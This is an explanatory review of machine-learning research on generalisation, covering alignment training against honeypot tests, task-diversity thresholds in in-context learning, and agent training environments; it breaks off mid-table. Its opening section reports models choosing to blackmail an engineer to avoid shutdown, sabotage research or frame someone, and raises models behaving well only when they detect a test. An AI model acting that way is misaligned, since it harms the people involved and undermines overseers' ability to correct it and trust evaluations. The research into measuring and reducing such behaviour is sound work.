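*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic to make good behaviour generalise broadly. The work started from fictional scenarios, called honeypots, in which a model works on its own with tools such as email and finds an unethical way to reach its goal. In one scenario, it can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over these three, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

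They first generated scenarios similar to the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and avoid deception, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss ethics. In one example, the model refuses to alter performance data because that would be falsification, and decides to challenge the unfair metric through proper channels. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

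All the transcripts in both datasets showed the model behaving correctly, so the difference in results must come from how the responses were written. The most obvious difference between the datasets is in the reasons given, but novelty may also have played a part. The model wrote the responses in the first dataset without special instructions, and it already behaved well in most scenarios, so training on those responses may have taught it little.

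The team also built a dataset in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma, and the model gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Although the model doesn't act on its own in these conversations, training on 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot data with ethical reasoning.

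| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size in tokens | Unethical actions in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice about dilemmas did little unless the answers were of high quality. In the last step of producing the advice, a fresh copy of Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out only an earlier step, in which Claude improved the prompts, raised the rate to just 2 per cent. But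 rewriting an answer can change what it recommends as well as the reasons it gives. A cleaner test would keep the recommendations the same and remove only the reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration that explained the character's decisions. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The team doesn't know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

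The company ran all of these tests on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results and that nobody fully understands why the methods work.

### Why training near the test did not help elsewhere

Anthropic also runs an automated audit that tests for many kinds of misbehaviour across a wide range of situations. Training on honeypots did not improve held-out results on this audit, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic had seen the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on synthetic honeypots. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

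Kutasov and colleagues think that training so close to the test fixes a symptom and leaves the underlying problem. Shortcuts are a plausible explanation. In the honeypot data, good behaviour always occurs in the same plot, with a strong goal, a threat to it and a tempting piece of information. A model could learn to behave well only when it recognises that plot, just as the image classifier learned to use the grass. The audit can reveal this because most of its situations have a different plot. The advice data don't put the model in that plot, so a model trained on them had to learn something that applies to both in order to do better on the honeypots, such as how to weigh a goal against honesty and oversight. Nobody has yet examined the internals of these models to check this explanation.

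The larger honeypot dataset also contained ethical reasoning, and the model trained on it matched the advice model on the honeypots but did worse on the audit. Including ethical reasoning is therefore not enough on its own, because a model that sees it in only one kind of situation may learn to reason well only there. Training on the test also makes the test less useful to developers, since a good score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

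### The argument for broader alignment training

Some researchers conclude that developers should include more kinds of decision in alignment training, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to gain power, or how to reason about one's own goals. Developers could also vary the circumstances of each decision, including its wording, length and setting. Otherwise, they have to hope that good behaviour in small tasks will extend to decisions with much higher stakes. Even a small proportion of broader examples might reduce the risk that it won't.

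Critics reply that extraordinary scenarios tend to look artificial. A model that learns to recognise them as tests might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. It is also hard to know which kinds of variety matter. For example, a model may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check, and training examples in which someone can always check would fit both.

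Kutasov and colleagues tested the second kind of widening. Their standard safety training consisted mostly of chats in which a user makes a harmful request. They added descriptions of tools to some of these chats and made the system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model) longer and more varied, but left the user's requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model still improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant margin.

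This result supports variety, since only the situations changed and the lesson stayed the same. It also supports the coverage view. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models misbehaved in the honeypots largely because nearly all their safety training had been ordinary chat without tools. The gains from varied situations, advice and documents also added up, so the company's experience gives no reason to choose between variety and better lessons.

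### Selecting a representation or forming one

Supporters of the multitask view can also reply that a narrow dataset may have broad effects only because it selects a representation that varied pretraining had already built. On this account, training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code makes a model use a representation of malice that it formed during pretraining, from billions of pages about people and their motives.

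Several findings support this view. Drake and Eberstadt found that the direction associated with misaligned answers was already readable in the base model, before any chat training. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding this kind of direction to another model that shared only the base model's pretraining raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics examples in the original model's prompt, which changes no weights. The opinions it expressed on other subjects shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, though much less, so the association between economic and other opinions must already have existed. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between prompts from activity recorded before fine-tuning.

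This evidence doesn't prove that fine-tuning only selects from what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning may not use a direction that already exists in the model. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent. If training had only strengthened that direction, the rate should have fallen. The constitution documents may also do more than select, since they contain a detailed description of a character that the model had not seen in pretraining.

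To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control what a model learns before fine-tuning. They could adapt the CLIP study's method from drawings to language by training two models on equal amounts of text, one without any descriptions of malicious people. But so much human writing involves malice that filtering it out would be very difficult.

An invented world would be easier to control. Researchers could pretrain two small models on stories about characters with five made-up habits. In the first model's stories, a character with one habit always has the other four. In the second model's stories, each habit is just as common but occurs independently of the others. The researchers would then fine-tune both models to show one habit and test them for the other four. If only the first model showed them, fine-tuning would have selected a connection built in pretraining. If both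 models did, fine-tuning would have formed the connection in the second.

The same set-up could test whether explanations help a model generalise. Researchers would fine-tune another copy of the second model on the same habit, adding explanations based on a principle from which all five habits follow, without mentioning the other four. If this copy acquired all five habits while the copy trained without explanations acquired only one, the model would have learned from the explanations a general representation that it had not learned in pretraining.

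## How many tasks it takes to move from memorising to generalising

A model that learns in context can work out which of its training tasks the examples in a prompt come from and apply what it remembers, or it can infer the rule from the examples alone. Remembering doesn't help with a task outside the training set. In experiments, small transformers memorise their training tasks when there are few of them, but learn to infer the rule when there are many. The number of tasks needed to generalise ranges from under a hundred to tens of thousands, depending on both the model and the data. Some models that have learned to generalise go back to memorising if training continues.

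### Two ideal predictors

The cleanest experiments use linear regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 examples. The input x in each example is a list of eight random numbers, and the output is

y = w · x + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.25. The eight weights in w are the task, and the model has to predict each output from the examples before it. Before training, the team drew M vectors at random and used only those. The inputs and the noise were new in every prompt, so the tasks were the only thing the model could memorise.

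This setting has the advantage that the best possible predictor has an exact formula, both for the training tasks and for new ones. If the task is certain to be one of the M training vectors, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that wᵢ makes on the examples so far, so a vector that fits them badly gets almost no weight. This is the memorising predictor. If the task could be any vector from the bell-shaped distribution that the M vectors came from, the best estimate is ridge regression:

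ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and y lists their outputs. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty matters less as the examples accumulate.

A case with two weights shows how the predictors differ. Suppose the training tasks are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prompt comes from a new task between them, (0.6, 0.8). Without noise, the prompt's two examples are the input (1, 0) with output 0.6 and the input (0, 1) with output 0.8. The first training vector predicts 1 and 0, so E₁ = 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. The second predicts 0 and 1, so E₂ = 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.4. With σ² = 0.25, the memorising predictor weights the two vectors in proportion to e^(−1.6) and e^(−0.8). This gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69, so its estimate is (0.31, 0.69). For ridge regression, XᵀX is the identity matrix, so the estimate is the outputs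 divided by 1.25, or (0.48, 0.64). The table also covers a prompt that repeats the two examples eight times, and both prompts for a training task.

| Task in the prompt | Examples | Memorising estimate | Squared error | Ridge estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task (1, 0) | 2 | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.0006 | (0.80, 0) | 0.04 |
| Training task (1, 0) | 16 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.0000 | (0.97, 0) | 0.0009 |
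| New task (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (0.31, 0.69) | 0.096 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.04 |
| New task (0.6, 0.8) | 16 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.40 | (0.58, 0.78) | 0.0009 |

The memorising predictor is nearly exact on the training task after two examples. More examples make it worse on the new task, because almost all the weight moves to the closest training vector, so its estimate settles on that vector.

### Where the switch happens

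Raventós and colleagues compared the transformers' predictions with both formulas. Their main model had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the memorising predictor, so it was close to optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression. The team also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training vectors. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the memorising predictor. One trained on 1,024 did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

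The improvement was gradual, with no obvious threshold, so the team looked for one by keeping the tasks the same and training on two or four times as many prompts. Extra training on the same tasks should encourage memorising, and it did with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression instead. The team's task-diversity threshold lies between these two numbers, at the point where further training on the same tasks stops harming performance on new tasks and starts to help. Performance on new tasks begins to improve with far fewer training tasks, from about 64.

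The threshold depends on the model. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, but was also less accurate overall. Adding layers to this small model or widening it raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model can memorise more. Widening the main model did not change its threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made performance worse, so a lower threshold does not always mean a better model.

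The threshold also grew with the number of weights in each task, roughly doubling each time that number doubled, from 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. A strict version of the coverage view would predict much faster growth, because the number of vectors needed to fill a space densely grows exponentially with its dimension, which here is the number of weights.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses a model simple enough for equations to describe its training. With ten-dimensional tasks, the loss on new tasks rose during training if there were 10 training tasks and fell steadily if there were 100. The pattern is the same as in the transformers, but the switch comes with far fewer tasks.

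Counting tasks is informative here partly because the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. When the training vectors came from a narrow cap of a sphere, adding more of them did not help with tasks from the far side. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, therefore define diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. They show that such diversity can let a model generalise to tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution. Such diversity can also speed up training, because the model first learns the structure that the tasks share and then learns their differences much faster. Experiments with GPT-2-type transformers agreed with the theory.

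### Generalising by missing the training optimum

In the cow example, the animal-only rule fitted the training data as well as any other rule. In linear regression in context, however, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, lower than that of ridge regression. A transformer that fully minimised its training loss would therefore fail on new tasks. The models above the threshold generalised because they did not reach this minimum, and with more training prompts they moved closer to ridge regression even though this reduced their accuracy on the training tasks.

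Raventós and colleagues found that even with 32,768 training vectors, the memorising predictor was much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the two predictors are not practically the same. They also tested whether the transformer might be memorising the vectors imprecisely because there are so many. They replaced each training vector in the memorising formula with a small cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

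Something in training must therefore favour the general method. The team suspects a form of implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training process without an explicit penalty. Some evidence comes from averaging the weights of two small models, one trained on M tasks and the other on a fresh task for every prompt. When M was about 8,000 or more, the averaged model had almost the same training loss as the two originals, which suggests the originals had found closely related solutions. With fewer tasks, averaging raised the loss considerably.

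The models also learned more than a general method for regression. When the team drew the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the models trained on more tasks than the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution. They had evidently learned the distribution of tasks from a finite sample, which is close to what Baxter hoped for in his theory.

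### Whether memorising ever stops

With fewer tasks than the threshold, a model can generalise for a while and then lose the ability, which is called transient generalisation. In the small transformers, the distance from ridge regression fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose as the model began to memorise. The minimum came later with more tasks, and the number of steps needed to reach it grew roughly as the square root of M up to about 1,000 tasks. Above the threshold, the distance kept falling, even when Raventós and colleagues trained for four times as long.

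Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the conclusion that memorising stops at the threshold. They measure the relative distance

½ × (1 + (distance from generalising − distance from memorising)/(distance between the two)),

which is 0 for a model identical to the generalising predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorising predictor. A model can approach both at once. If the predictors are 1.0 apart, a model might begin 0.5 from the generalising one and 0.9 from the memorising one, and later be 0.4 and 0.7 away. Its absolute distance from the generalising predictor has fallen, but its relative distance has risen from 0.30 to 0.35. Wurgaft and colleagues found this in linear regression with 256 and 512 tasks. The models continued to generalise well for all 100,000 training steps, yet they approached the memorising predictor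 faster than the generalising one.

Both findings can be right, since they are based on different measures. Wurgaft and colleagues also used far fewer tasks than the 16,384 in the earlier experiment, and counted the threshold as passed because generalisation lasted for the whole run. They show that a model that seems safely past the threshold may still be memorising slowly. They expect it would eventually lose the ability to generalise, but they did not train for long enough to see this.

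They explain the pattern as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose the model's predictions are a mixture of the two predictors, and η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising. Then

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence from the training data builds up, and β, a constant inside ΔC, controls how heavily complexity counts. Early in training N is small, so complexity matters most and the model favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit can outweigh its complexity.

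The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which happens at

N* = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks increase N* in two ways. The memorising predictor has to store more vectors, so ΔC rises, and its advantage on the training tasks shrinks, so ΔL falls. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would make N* 16 times as large. On this account, a threshold appears at the number of tasks where N* becomes longer than any actual training run. Generalisation would be permanent only if the two predictors became practically identical.

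Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a simple classification task and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted its three constants to part of the results from each set of 11 training runs. In linear regression, the fitted formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Networks with wider layers memorised more, and the formula accounts for this with a smaller fitted penalty for complexity.

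The theory's weakest part is its measure of complexity, because the length of a compressed computer program may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to learn the same thing. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to make the formula fit. The theory also predicts that models trained for long enough will always memorise completely when memorising has the lower loss, but some models levelled off partway. Gradually reducing the size of the training steps sometimes brought them closer to the prediction, though the result depended heavily on the schedule.

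### Two circuits and two thresholds

A formula can predict a model's outputs without showing how the network computes them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces this computation in a small two-layer transformer. The tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew K tables before training, and the network had to predict the next state in sequences from those K chains.

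After the sequence A B A B A C A, a network that only counts states predicts A with probability 4/7, although A has never followed A. A network that counts transitions predicts B with probability 2/3, because A was followed by B twice and by C once. The network can also use either kind of count to identify a chain from the training set, which gives it four possible strategies. Earlier work had found that transformers pass through these strategies in distinct phases.

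| Strategy | Information taken from the sequence | Basis of the prediction | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count states | How often each state occurs | The counts themselves | Works, but ignores the current state |
| Count transitions | What has followed the current state | The counts themselves | Optimal |
| Recognise the chain by its states | How often each state occurs | The stored table of a training chain | Fails |
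| Recognise the chain by its transitions | Which pairs of states occur | The stored table of a training chain | Fails |

Every network began by counting states. Networks trained on few chains then learned to recognise the chains, first by their states and later by their transitions. Networks trained on many chains switched abruptly to counting transitions.

The network counts transitions with an induction head, a two-step circuit that researchers first identified in large language models. The first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each position. The second layer attends to positions where this record matches the current state and retrieves the states at those positions. In the example, it attends to the three positions that follow an A and retrieves B, B and C.

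Recognising a chain by its transitions takes a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again records the previous state, and the feedforward layer after it turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. This average is a task vector that identifies the chain. The last feedforward layer combines it with the current state to retrieve the right row of the stored table. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted with the other chain's probabilities, much as function vectors make a language model switch tasks.

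The first threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on which circuit forms sooner. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as their number grows. If the network's output is a mixture of the two circuits' predictions, gradient descent gives more weight to whichever circuit is currently better. The other circuit then has less influence on the output, so it receives smaller updates and falls further behind. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in their random seed, some formed an induction head early and the rest had still not formed one after 50,000 steps.

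Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit. Slowing the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorising, by giving the network the chain's identity directly, raised it tenfold. These interventions are stronger evidence than a good fit to the outputs, because the theory predicted whether each would raise or lower the threshold.

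The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, probably depends on how many chains the network can encode. Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first and the network generalises, but the task recognition head eventually takes over because its training loss is lower. The duration of this transient generalisation grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so a network trained on 6,000 chains would generalise for about nine times as long as one trained on 4,000. According to the theory, a network trained on more than 7,000 chains would generalise indefinitely.

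The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from shorter runs, because no run can confirm directly that a network will never memorise. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. To find what limits how many chains a network can memorise, the researchers built a minimal version of the task recognition head. The number it could memorise grew approximately exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored table cut the number by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs made hardly any difference. Retrieving the right probabilities is therefore much harder for the network than telling the chains apart.

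The task recognition head can also generalise. With many chains and a task vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities, the minimal version predicted new chains almost perfectly without an induction head. Finding a task vector in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model has memorised its tasks.

The two thresholds help make sense of the regression results. The point near 64 tasks, where the main model began to depart from the memorising predictor, resembles the first threshold. The point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, where extra training stopped encouraging memorisation, resembles the second. It was lower for a smaller model, as we would expect if capacity sets the limit. This is only an analogy, because nobody has traced the same circuits in the regression models. It also leaves a disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues over whether a network with too many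 tasks could eventually memorise them all. It never could if capacity sets the upper limit, but a long enough run would memorise them if the limit comes only from the time that memorising takes.

### Fixed features and learned features

Architecture can matter as much as the number of tasks. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared two simple models on nonlinear regression. Each output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a nonlinear function that is the same for every task. The weights define the task.

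Both models have a single attention layer without the usual softmax function, but they apply the nonlinear step at different points. The kernel learner first expands the inputs into a fixed set of features, including squares and products, and then applies attention to them. The feature learner applies attention to the original inputs and then learns a curve that turns the result into a prediction. With 32 inputs, the kernel learner has 559 features and 559² (about 312,000) attention weights to train, while the feature learner has 32² (1,024) attention weights.

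The researchers trained both models on 24 tasks and measured the average squared error. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Model | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Kernel learner | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |

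With enough prompts, the kernel learner did better than the other model on the training tasks but much worse on new ones. A developer who tested the models only with new prompts from the training tasks would therefore choose the one that generalises worse. More prompts from the same 24 tasks would not fix this. Gu and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited prompts, the errors on new tasks would settle at about 0.67 and 0.36.

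The multitask theory suggests why. Twenty-four vectors can't span 32 dimensions, so both models lack information about some directions. The kernel learner lacks information about far more directions, because it has to span 559 dimensions with the same 24 tasks.

Adding tasks helped both models. In a version with 24 inputs, increasing the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the number of prompts at 1.2 million narrowed the gap between training tasks and new tasks for both. However, the kernel learner became less accurate on its training tasks and lost its advantage there at around 40 tasks.

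The feature learner tunes its curve to the number of examples in the training prompts, so it can do worse when a test prompt is much longer or shorter. The kernel learner always benefits from more examples, but it needs far more of them to learn the curved part of the function, on the order of the square of the number of inputs.

Both models are much simpler than a transformer. Most of the theory relies on the replica method, a technique from physics that is well established but not mathematically rigorous, though the predictions closely matched the simulations. The new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which model would perform better on tasks from a different distribution.

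### What carries over to large language models

The mechanisms carry over to large language models better than the numbers do. Large models contain induction heads and form task vectors, but according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody has yet found the circuit that builds these vectors. It is therefore unclear whether large models recognise tasks the way the small transformer recognises chains.

Raventós and colleagues draw two lessons for language models. The first is that a larger dataset can make in-context learning worse if it adds no new tasks and the model is below the threshold. The second is that a moderate variety of tasks might be enough for a model to solve many tasks quite unlike anything in its training text. Their experiments support the first lesson better than the second, because the new tasks they tested were new vectors for the same kind of problem, whereas a new task in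 language may be a different kind of problem.

It is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks. Translation from English to French could count as one task, or as thousands if translating legal contracts and translating song lyrics count as separate tasks. In the regression and Markov chain experiments, every task was equally likely to appear, but in web text a few tasks are very common and most are rare. A language model could therefore be past the threshold for one family of tasks and far below it for another.

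The effect of scale is uncertain too. Larger models can store more tasks, which should raise the threshold, but developers train them on more text, which contains more tasks. The small experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Memorising is also useful for a model that is mostly given familiar tasks, because recognising a task takes fewer examples than inferring it. But users also need the model to infer the rule when the task is unfamiliar.

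A controlled experiment could measure the threshold in a language model. Researchers could invent a family of tasks, such as codes that replace each letter with a symbol, and mix coded sentences into ordinary training text. They would train several models from scratch, varying the number of codes from 16 to 100,000 while keeping the total amount of coded text the same, and test them on new codes. Because they would have generated the codes themselves, they could calculate what an ideal memorising model and an ideal generalising model would predict.

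They would then train on twice as much text with the same codes. If accuracy on new codes fell, the model would be below the threshold, and if it rose, the model would be above it. They would repeat this with larger models to see whether the threshold grows with size, and test versions saved during training to see whether generalisation is transient. Making some codes a thousand times more common than others would test the effect of frequency. The result would hold for codes of this kind, and they would need a second family of tasks, such as invented grammars, to find out whether the threshold is similar for other kinds of task.

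## Whether more training environments make agents and robots more general

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by calling tools, searching the web or moving a robot's arm. Developers can train an agent more in the environments they already have, which takes little extra work, or they can build new ones. The usual way to compare the two comes from Procgen, a collection of video games in which a program generates the levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a limited number of levels, tested them on other levels, and repeated this with larger training sets. Later studies have used puzzles, databases and homes instead of game levels.

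### Four hundred puzzle generators

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest version of this test on language models in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments by hand, each of which generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku grid, and checks the answers automatically. The model has to work out its answer in text, without running code. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, the environment creates an integration problem by generating a function and differentiating it, then checks the model's answer by differentiating that too.

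A generator can produce endless problems, but they can become too easy. If a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. RLVE therefore raises the difficulty by one level whenever the model gets at least 90 per cent of answers right at the current highest level. This makes the comparison fairer, because a model trained in only one environment still gets problems hard enough to learn from.

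Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 environments for testing. They trained each of four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other environments. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and they used the same training procedure throughout. For every model, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with the number of training environments. The single environment was multiplication, which can generate unlimited new problems, so a shortage of data does not explain why training on it alone gave the lowest accuracy.

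The larger training sets also contained environments more similar to the test environments. The test environments include SkyscraperPuzzle, DoubleStackSorting and CountdownClose, while the set of 256 includes SkyscraperSumPuzzle, SingleStackSorting and CountdownEqual. The set of 16 has none of these. This similarity could explain some of the improvement. Comparing results on test environments with and without a similar training environment would show how much, but the published curves combine all 50 test environments.

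The team also tested whether the training helped on less similar tasks. They took a model that another group had trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving, and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. More training on the original problems raised it by only 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation. Puzzle training can evidently help on benchmarks it does not target. But this test compared new data with data on which the model had already stopped improving, so it gives little evidence about how many of the 400 environments were needed.

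Even within RLVE, the way difficulty was set mattered as well as the number of environments. Models trained on the same 256 environments did consistently worse when the range of difficulty was fixed than when it adapted to the model.

### Databases and tools

Puzzles end with a single answer, whereas an agent that books flights has to check availability, make the booking and update a calendar, and each action changes what it can do next. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated the building of environments for this kind of multi-step task. One AI agent collected web data on a given theme and organised them into a database, and another wrote and tested tools for reading and changing it. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

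The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of these environments and tested it on parts of three benchmarks that other groups had built. The average score over four domains rose from 18.4 per cent with no environments to 38.5 per cent with all of them. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and later gains were smaller.

The starting score matches that of the original model before any agent training. The full training procedure began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 40,000 worked examples. Some of the rise from zero may therefore come from learning to use tools at all, so comparing 10 environments with 1,978 is more informative. Even for that comparison, it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the number of tasks or the amount of computation stayed the same. Half of the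 total gain came from one domain, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 per cent.

After training in nearly two thousand environments, the model's results outside these four domains were less even. On one of the benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 19.1 per cent of tasks involving a Postgres database, up from 4.8. It completed only 4.4 per cent of those involving GitHub and 3.6 per cent of those involving Notion, a note-taking service, where the original model had completed none. On one group of tool calls that the original model handled well, accuracy fell from 90.2 to 83.3 per cent.

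Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, did well with far fewer environments. They built 85 in seven domains, including commerce, travel and finance, and trained models on 2,575 conversations set in them. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.1 to 30.8. A competing model trained on 191 environments and 11,572 tasks scored 29.6, and another trained on 526 environments and 3,315 tasks scored 25.5. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 526 environments slightly lowered its average score.

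Xu and colleagues compared models that the other teams had released. These shared a starting model but differed in their environments, tasks and training methods. The comparison is good evidence that the number of environments is a poor guide to quality across projects, but it can't show what caused the difference in quality. Xu and colleagues attribute some of the difference to more natural requests, which they produced by rewriting the originals to leave out details that a real user wouldn't mention. When they tested the rewriting separately, on 250 examples, it raised scores by a point or less.

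They also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 of their environments, using the same procedure, and scores rose with each increase. Going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, which they see as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10, so the gain per environment may not have fallen.

The test conversations used different tools from the training environments but often covered similar subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32 to 44 per cent on airline customers' requests but fell from 22 to 13 per cent on telecom customers' requests. The seven training domains included travel but not telecoms, which fits the coverage view, although the telecom conversations may be unusual in other ways.

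### More tasks in one world

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that adding tasks to one environment can't replace adding environments. They define an environment by its rules, which determine what actions the agent can take, how the environment responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules. In an online shop, a million new shopping requests are a million tasks, but the search box and the checkout work the same way in all of them. An agent can learn to rely on these constants, and more requests in the same shop won't reveal the mistake. The rules of the shop play the same role here as the grass in the earlier example of cows on grass.

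Their formal version compares an agent's average success in its training environment, V(E₀), with its success V(E) in other environments E. They measure the mismatch as the average of

|V(E) − V(E₀)|

over the environments of interest. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time in its training shop, and 90 and 30 per cent of the time in two others. The mismatch is (10 + 50)/2, or 30 percentage points. Training on more tasks in the first shop is aimed only at raising V(E₀), so nothing in it ensures that the mismatch will shrink.

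The argument shows that training on more tasks in one world need not help an agent in others. It doesn't show that training in more worlds will help, and the paper reports no experiments. Zhang and colleagues concede that broader tasks may be all a developer needs if the agent will always work in one stable setting, and that careful human design is often the quickest way to a good environment.

Under their definition, two environments are different only if the agent could observe a difference by acting in them, so the numbers of environments in these studies measure different things. In each of RLVE's 400 environments, the agent reads a question in text and gives one answer. They are closer to 400 kinds of task in one world, and the gains from them are evidence that adding tasks helps. The environments in *Agent-World* differ in the actions available to the agent. Varying the rules can also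 take little work, as when Anthropic added unused tools to some of Claude's safety training.

### Five worlds with different rules

If agents learn general skills from each environment, training in one should help in others with different rules. Xi, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), using five established environments. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves making items from the game Minecraft, ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. They trained a model in one environment by reinforcement learning and tested it in all five. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

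| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
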